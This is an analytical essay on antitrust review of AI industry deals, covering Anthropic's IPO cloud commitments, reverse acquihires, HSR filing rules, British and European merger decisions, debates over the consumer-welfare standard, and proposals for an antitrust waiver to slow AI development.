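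Anthropic must also spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes all three cloud providers the committed amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

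Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that such shares generally gain votes only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold a large block, the buyer might therefore have to file under the HSR Act, but Amazon would not have to file for holding it. Even with votes, Amazon would not control Anthropic, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

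Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in the company to 23.6 percent if it converted them all. A 12 percent cap prevents this for now, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing.

The investors also keep some influence by paying in stages. In April 2026 Amazon promised up to $25 billion more, of which $20 billion depends on milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The same contracts include an especially direct form of circular finance, in which the chip company Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the quarterly fees. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash.

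Compared with 2023, the cloud contracts look less like a circular arrangement in which the cloud companies get their investment back. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested in it, and its commitment to Google is nearly four times Google's investment. Anthropic will have to get most of that money from customers and other investors, and its obligations are now much larger.

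### More competitors or more dependence

The investments have helped finance strong competitors to the investors' own products. Anthropic sells to many of the businesses that buy Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. In the Google search case, the DOJ at first asked the court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would help larger competitors. The DOJ said a forced sale might have unintended consequences in a changing industry.

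The two developers have also been freer to change suppliers than the FTC's staff feared. Anthropic buys from all three large cloud companies, and OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft. But these are the most successful independent developers, and they have more bargaining power than almost any other startup. Their experience is weak evidence of whether a smaller company can get enough chips when the cloud companies have promised so much capacity to their partners.

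Anthropic's prospectus supports some of the staff's other concerns. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that the cloud companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Sales through their marketplaces grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and let those companies see its prices and contract terms. The cloud companies may also put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that a partner has misused its position. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

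The greater danger may be a fall in demand. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If annual revenue fell from $60 billion to $25 billion at a developer that owes cloud companies $30 billion a year, the developer would have to borrow, find new investors or renegotiate with the cloud companies, which are also its competitors. In return for new terms, the cloud companies could ask for exclusive rights, more shares or the whole company.

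*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's plans for its own data centers, which might eventually reduce its dependence on the cloud companies. The $81.3 billion it raised in the listing also makes it less reliant on them for capital. If Anthropic did have to renegotiate its cloud contracts, the new terms normally would not require an HSR filing, although a purchase of the whole company would. The agencies might learn of those terms from Anthropic's disclosures to its shareholders, but the company has already redacted chip prices and revenue targets in the contracts it published.

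## Whether the consumer-welfare standard is what lets AI deals escape review

Critics of modern antitrust often blame its weakness on the consumer-welfare standard. *The Consumer-welfare Standard Should Cease to Be the North Star of Antitrust*, for example, argues that court rulings based on the standard have made the law "largely toothless". Applied to the AI deals, this criticism amounts to three claims.

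1. Large firms complete important AI deals before the agencies have reviewed them.
2. They can do this because antitrust law judges mergers by their effect on consumers.
3. Even if the agencies reviewed the deals, they could not stop them under that standard, because nobody can prove that the loss of a young company will hurt consumers years later.

AI deals do largely escape advance review, but the consumer-welfare standard is not the reason. Harm to future competition is hard to prove, mostly because of the evidence judges require, and judges could change that requirement without changing the law's goal.

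Many critics of weak enforcement would keep the consumer-welfare standard. Melamed (2020), in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, distinguishes "mainstream progressives", who think enforcement has been too lax but would strengthen it within the standard, from the New Brandeis critics, who would replace the standard. Salop (2021), in *Dominant Digital Platforms*, argues that antitrust has become too permissive toward both mergers and exclusion by dominant firms. The mainstream progressives and the New Brandeis critics both want more enforcement and disagree mainly about whether that requires a new standard.

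### What the companies avoid

Reverse acquihires and purchases of non-voting shares do escape advance review, but large takeovers do not, because companies still have to report them. The agencies can investigate an unreported deal later, but by then the staff may have moved, and a court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

### Why no filing is due

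The duty to file depends on how the HSR Act and the FTC define voting securities, non-corporate interests and assets, and none of these definitions refers to consumers.

Suppose Congress amended Section 7 to make courts preserve small firms and limit concentrated private power. Nvidia would still not have to report a non-exclusive license, because the definitions in the HSR Act would be the same. Suppose instead that Congress left Section 7 alone and the FTC counted a license as an asset whenever most of the startup's staff moved to the licensee. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had to report its license from Inflection and wait before closing, even though a court would still judge the deal by its effect on buyers.

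The dates are also evidence against the claim. Congress passed the HSR Act two years before *The Antitrust Paradox* appeared and three years before the Supreme Court adopted Bork's phrase.

Bork's influence may still have mattered indirectly. Officials who believe that most mergers help consumers have little reason to demand notice of more of them, and that belief may have made it easier for Congress to raise the reporting threshold in 2001. But the main argument for raising it was that it would save staff time, which someone with a different goal for antitrust could also have accepted. Lina Khan, the best-known New Brandeis writer, was running the FTC when Microsoft hired Inflection's staff. Under her, the agency left non-exclusive licenses outside the filing rules even when it adopted a longer filing form.

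### How foreign authorities separated the two questions

Merger authorities abroad also judge deals mainly by their effect on competition and consumers, but their laws cover different transactions. Their decisions therefore help separate whether the law covers a deal from whether the deal is harmful.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, a goal close to the American one. But it found that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because British law covers "enterprises". *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that an enterprise can be any part of a business's activities, including a group of employees and their know-how if they enable the activity to continue. The CMA regarded the development team as the core of the business because AI technology quickly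 becomes obsolete without continued development. It concluded that hiring such a team might count as a merger even if the buyer received nothing else.

The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA calculated from visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 percent of British use, with Inflection contributing at most 5 percentage points. It counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019.

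The CMA then found that customers had not lost an important competitor. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share and had failed to keep or add many users. Rival developers did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as a threat, and they could have copied many of the features it was developing. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models preferred them to those of established suppliers. The CMA opened its formal inquiry on July 16, 2024, and cleared the deal on September 4, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

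British officials considered innovation and future plans under a standard that protects consumers, and found that Inflection was a weak competitor. Their finding is good evidence about Inflection but little evidence about a more valuable startup such as Groq. Microsoft had announced the hiring in March, so even Britain's wide definition of a merger did not produce a review before the staff moved.

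Most of the other European decisions on AI deals ended at the question of coverage.

| Deal | Authority and date | Did merger law cover it? | Finding on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | No, because OpenAI did too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence | None |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, May 2024 | No, because Microsoft had gained too little influence | None |
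| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, September 2024 | Yes | No substantial harm |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | No, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined share were too small | None |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | No, because Alphabet had gained too little influence | None |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | No, because Inflection did too little business in Germany | None |
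| Nvidia and Run:ai | European Commission, December 2024 | Yes, after Italy referred it | No substantial harm |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | No, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control | None |

The CMA examined whether the French AI developer Mistral had come to depend on Microsoft. It found their agreements too minor for that, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024). In the much longer OpenAI inquiry, the CMA asked for comments in December 2023 and decided fifteen months later that the partnership did not qualify for investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). In six of the eight decisions, the CMA made no finding on whether consumers would lose, so using a goal other than consumer welfare could not have changed the result.

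The dispute over Run:ai was also about whether regulators could review the deal. Nvidia agreed in 2024 to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. Run:ai's sales were too small to make the deal reportable in the EU or Italy. But Italian law lets the national authority call in smaller deals for review if they may threaten competition, and Italy asked the European Commission to review this one. The Commission agreed to do so and cleared the purchase because customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software.

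Nvidia then challenged the Commission's right to review the deal. It relied on a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that stopped the Commission from taking referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. Italy had that power under its call-in law, so Nvidia had to argue that such a law is not enough. It complained that companies cannot plan if an authority may ask for a filing after they have checked every threshold.

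In 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines to replace its existing ones. Guidelines can change how the Commission assesses harm, but not which deals it may review, because the EU's merger regulation sets its jurisdiction.

### Proving the loss of a future competitor

If the agencies received a filing for every AI deal, the consumer-welfare standard would not prevent a court from blocking one that reduced innovation. Hovenkamp describes the standard's aim as the highest sustainable output, "measured by quantity, quality, or innovation". The FTC's victory over Edwards Lifesciences in January 2026 concerned a device that nobody had yet brought to market.

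Evidence is a bigger obstacle. Hovenkamp points out in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* that most young technology firms show only speculative promise when a large firm buys them, and many have almost no market share. The startups that could threaten a dominant platform are often not its direct competitors, because a startup that copies the platform is unlikely to overtake it, while one that sells something different might. Courts and agencies, however, look most closely at mergers between direct competitors.

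The probability threshold the court set in *Within* would protect few startups of this kind. Suppose one has a 5 percent chance of becoming a serious rival to a dominant chip company, and consumers would gain $20 billion from lower prices and better chips if it succeeded. If the dominant company absorbs it, consumers lose $1 billion on average (5 percent of $20 billion). But there is a 95 percent chance that they lose nothing, so a judge who requires harm to be more likely than not has to allow the deal.

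The deal may also benefit consumers. If the startup's engineers improve the dominant company's chips in ways worth $300 million to buyers, the expected loss falls to $700 million. But if the startup had only a 1 percent chance of success, the expected loss from reduced competition is $200 million, and buyers gain $100 million overall. The deal harms buyers on balance only if that chance was above 1.5 percent. No expert can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so even a judge who accepts the method may not know how to rule.

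Hemphill (2020) argues in *Uncertain Harms* that courts should still begin with the expected loss. If they treat every unlikely harm as zero, they will rarely make mistakes, but those mistakes will be very harmful. A dominant firm also has a reason to buy potential rivals as early as possible, before anyone can show that they would probably have succeeded.

Courts already use similar reasoning elsewhere. Hemphill's best example is a settlement in which a brand-name drug maker pays a generic competitor to drop its patent challenge. If the challenge had a 20 percent chance of success, and success would have saved patients $1 billion, the settlement costs them $200 million on average. The Supreme Court refused to treat such settlements as harmless merely because the patent would probably have survived. It did so under the consumer-welfare standard, which is strong evidence that the standard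 does not require proof that a rival would probably have entered.

Hovenkamp adds that the government has more freedom than a private plaintiff, who must show an actual or threatened injury, because the statutes authorize the government to "prevent" violations. He compares this with drunk driving, which the state can punish even if the driver has hit nobody. Section 7 fits that approach because it covers acquisitions that "may" lessen competition, but he thinks later judges read the section much more narrowly than Congress wrote it.

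But an agency could reach the same $1 billion by claiming a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion benefit. A court could therefore reasonably insist on specific evidence, such as a working product, bids from other companies, or internal documents in which the buyer treats the startup as a threat.

Reviewing deals one at a time can also hide the harm. Suppose the chip company absorbs 14 startups, each with an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a serious rival. The chance that at least one would have succeeded is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. A judge who requires probable harm and considers each deal separately would allow all 14, even though together they probably eliminated a future rival.

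Hovenkamp regards repeated purchases of startups as closer to exclusion by a monopolist than to ordinary mergers, so Section 2 would be the natural law to use. This reasoning fits the hundreds of small acquisitions in the FTC's 2021 study better than it fits the reverse acquihires, because each large firm has made only a few of those.

*Nascent Competitors*, by Hemphill and Tim Wu, also recommends using Section 2 when the buyer has monopoly power, and suggests that the government can sometimes wait and sue once it has better information. Waiting worked poorly against Meta because the market changed before the trial. It would also work poorly for deals whose main asset is a team of engineers, who may have left the buyer by the time a court rules.

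Hiring itself can reduce competition in a way that the consumer-welfare standard covers. Suppose a team would add $100 million to a dominant firm's profit and $300 million to a competitor's, but the competitor's gains would cost the dominant firm $250 million. The dominant firm would pay up to $350 million for the team and outbid the competitor, even though the team would be less productive at the dominant firm.

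*Startup Acquisitions* (2023) calls this talent hoarding. In its economic model, a dominant firm is more likely to hoard talent than one of several equal firms, but hoarding does not occur if the startup can demand a high enough price. Regulators should therefore consider how much bargaining power the startup had. A startup running out of money has very little, so hoarding may be cheapest in the deals that companies defend as a soft landing.

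### The New Brandeis answer

New Brandeis critics can reply that the law's goal itself makes cases hard to prove, because a judge who has to find harm to consumers must predict prices and products years ahead. If the purpose of the law were to keep private power dispersed, the judge would not have to estimate the 5 percent or the $20 billion and could rely on facts known on the day of the deal: Nvidia was dominant, Groq was independent, and Groq's founder and core engineers now work for Nvidia.

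Critics of the consumer-welfare standard are right that replacing it would make cases easier to prove. But a court can also protect consumers by relying on simple facts, as Justice Brennan did in the Philadelphia National Bank case when he presumed harm from market shares. A similar presumption against dominant firms that absorb possible rivals would keep consumer welfare as the goal and spare the government much of the work of forecasting a deal's effects.

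Replacing the consumer-welfare standard would make more difference where the evidence shows that consumers lose nothing. Microsoft's deal with Inflection may be such a case. A judge who objected to Microsoft's size in itself could have blocked the deal even after accepting everything the CMA found.

Hovenkamp complains that the neo-Brandeisian movement has not explained how to apply its goals to particular practices, and the AI deals illustrate the difficulty. When Amazon hired Adept's founders, a very large company became larger, but it may also have become a stronger competitor to OpenAI and Google. Judges who wanted to disperse power could therefore disagree about whether the hiring helped or hurt that goal.

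Hovenkamp's other main objection is that nobody has shown that most people would accept higher prices in exchange for smaller firms. This is a serious problem for proposals to protect small shops from cheaper rivals. It matters less for AI deals, since keeping a chip startup independent might well lower prices.

### Which reform would close which gap

| Reform | What it would change | What it would leave unchanged |
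|---|---|---|
| Wider filing rules | Companies would have to report more licenses, hirings and investments, and then wait | The evidence needed to block a deal |
| Power to call in unreported deals | An agency could make companies pause a small or unusual deal | Deals the agency does not hear about, and the evidence needed |
| Reversed burden for dominant buyers | The buyer would lose if the evidence was inconclusive | Deals that nobody reports or investigates |
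| A different legal goal | Courts could block some deals that do not harm consumers | The filing rules |

Wider filing rules would address reverse acquihires most directly. They would restore the waiting period but would not strengthen a weak case. A power to call in deals would burden ordinary licensing less, because most companies would never have to file. The American agencies can already investigate any deal, so the useful part of such a power would be requiring companies to wait during the investigation. Companies would have less certainty, as Nvidia complained in the Run:ai case, but a short deadline for calling in a deal would reduce this problem.

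Several prominent groups have proposed reversing the burden of proof. Competition Policy International (2020) lists such proposals from a report by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a report for the European Commission, and economists and lawyers including Carl Shapiro, Jonathan Baker, Hemphill and Wu. The Democratic majority staff of a House antitrust subcommittee also recommended a presumption against dominant firms' purchases of startups.

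PYMNTS's *Analyzing Nascent Competitor Acquisitions Rationally* objects that this proposal would make every purchase by a covered firm presumptively unlawful, whatever its effects. The objection is accurate, and it is strongest when nobody can know what a startup would have become, because the firm then cannot rebut the presumption. But under the present rule, the same uncertainty allows harmful deals, because the government has to prove what would have happened.

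Reversing the burden might also achieve less than its supporters expect. In the example with the 5 percent chance, the dominant company could easily show that the startup would probably have failed. If the legal question were still whether harm was more likely than not, the company would win even though it bore the burden of proof. For the reversal to make a difference in such cases, courts would also have to count a small chance of a large loss as harm.

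In 2021, Hovenkamp proposed a different rule that now looks awkward. Under it, dominant platforms could acquire only non-exclusive rights to a startup's technology. Several firms can use the same patent or software at once, so the buyer could improve its own products while the startup remained an independent competitor.

The reverse acquihires use this kind of license, which lets both companies use the technology, but the startup also loses the people who would have developed it further, since they can't work full-time for both. Hovenkamp recognized that startups also have "human capital", but his remedy works only if enough of it stays at the startup. For AI startups, a rule about licenses would therefore need a companion rule about hiring large groups of employees, which would be harder to write without restricting ordinary job changes.

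Hovenkamp would apply cartel law to purchases that simply close a competitor. If a firm pays a rival $1 million to shut its plant, courts condemn the agreement automatically. If it buys the rival for $1 million and then shuts the plant, courts treat the deal as a merger and look for benefits. He sees no economic difference between the two, as long as the buyer never meant to use the plant. An AI company that paid a startup to abandon its product and then ignored its staff and technology would fit the same description. Most of the known reverse acquihires do not fit it, because the buyers have put the teams to work.

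### Whether blocked sales would discourage startups

The main economic objection to stricter rules is that fewer people would start or fund companies if they could not sell them to the largest firms. Hovenkamp agrees that investors favor startups with a good chance of being bought, but he considers this unhealthy because founders then build companies to sell rather than to compete. Dirk Auer and his co-authors doubt the case for tougher rules and call the gaps in merger enforcement "perceived deficiencies".

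The strength of the objection depends on what the next bidder would pay. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten startups, and one of the ten finds a buyer. If a dominant firm would pay $150 million, the investors expect $15 million for each startup they fund. If the law excludes that firm and the next bidder offers $110 million, they still expect $11 million, so they invest. If the next bidder offers only $80 million, they expect $8 million, so they don't invest.

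Hemphill thinks the effect would be small, because most startup sales would not be affected and other buyers are usually available. The Windsurf deal supports this view, since OpenAI had also tried to buy the company. Groq is a harder case, because few companies could have spent $20 billion on it. A dominant firm may also outbid everyone else partly because it gains from removing a competitor, and consumers don't benefit from preserving that part of the price. The objection applies mainly to rules that block deals. A duty to file usually delays a sale by a month, which is unlikely to deter many investors.

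### Agreements to slow AI development

The goal of antitrust law matters more when AI companies want permission to compete less. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and on September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of their products (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Such an agreement would delay better products for buyers, while any gain in safety would go to the whole public. Courts applying the consumer-welfare standard may have no way to count that gain. FTC chairman Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both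 new regulations and an antitrust exemption, and he feared that regulation would protect established firms from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful. Guidance would help companies that want to share test results or agree on safety standards, but it could not protect them from private lawsuits over an agreement to delay products.
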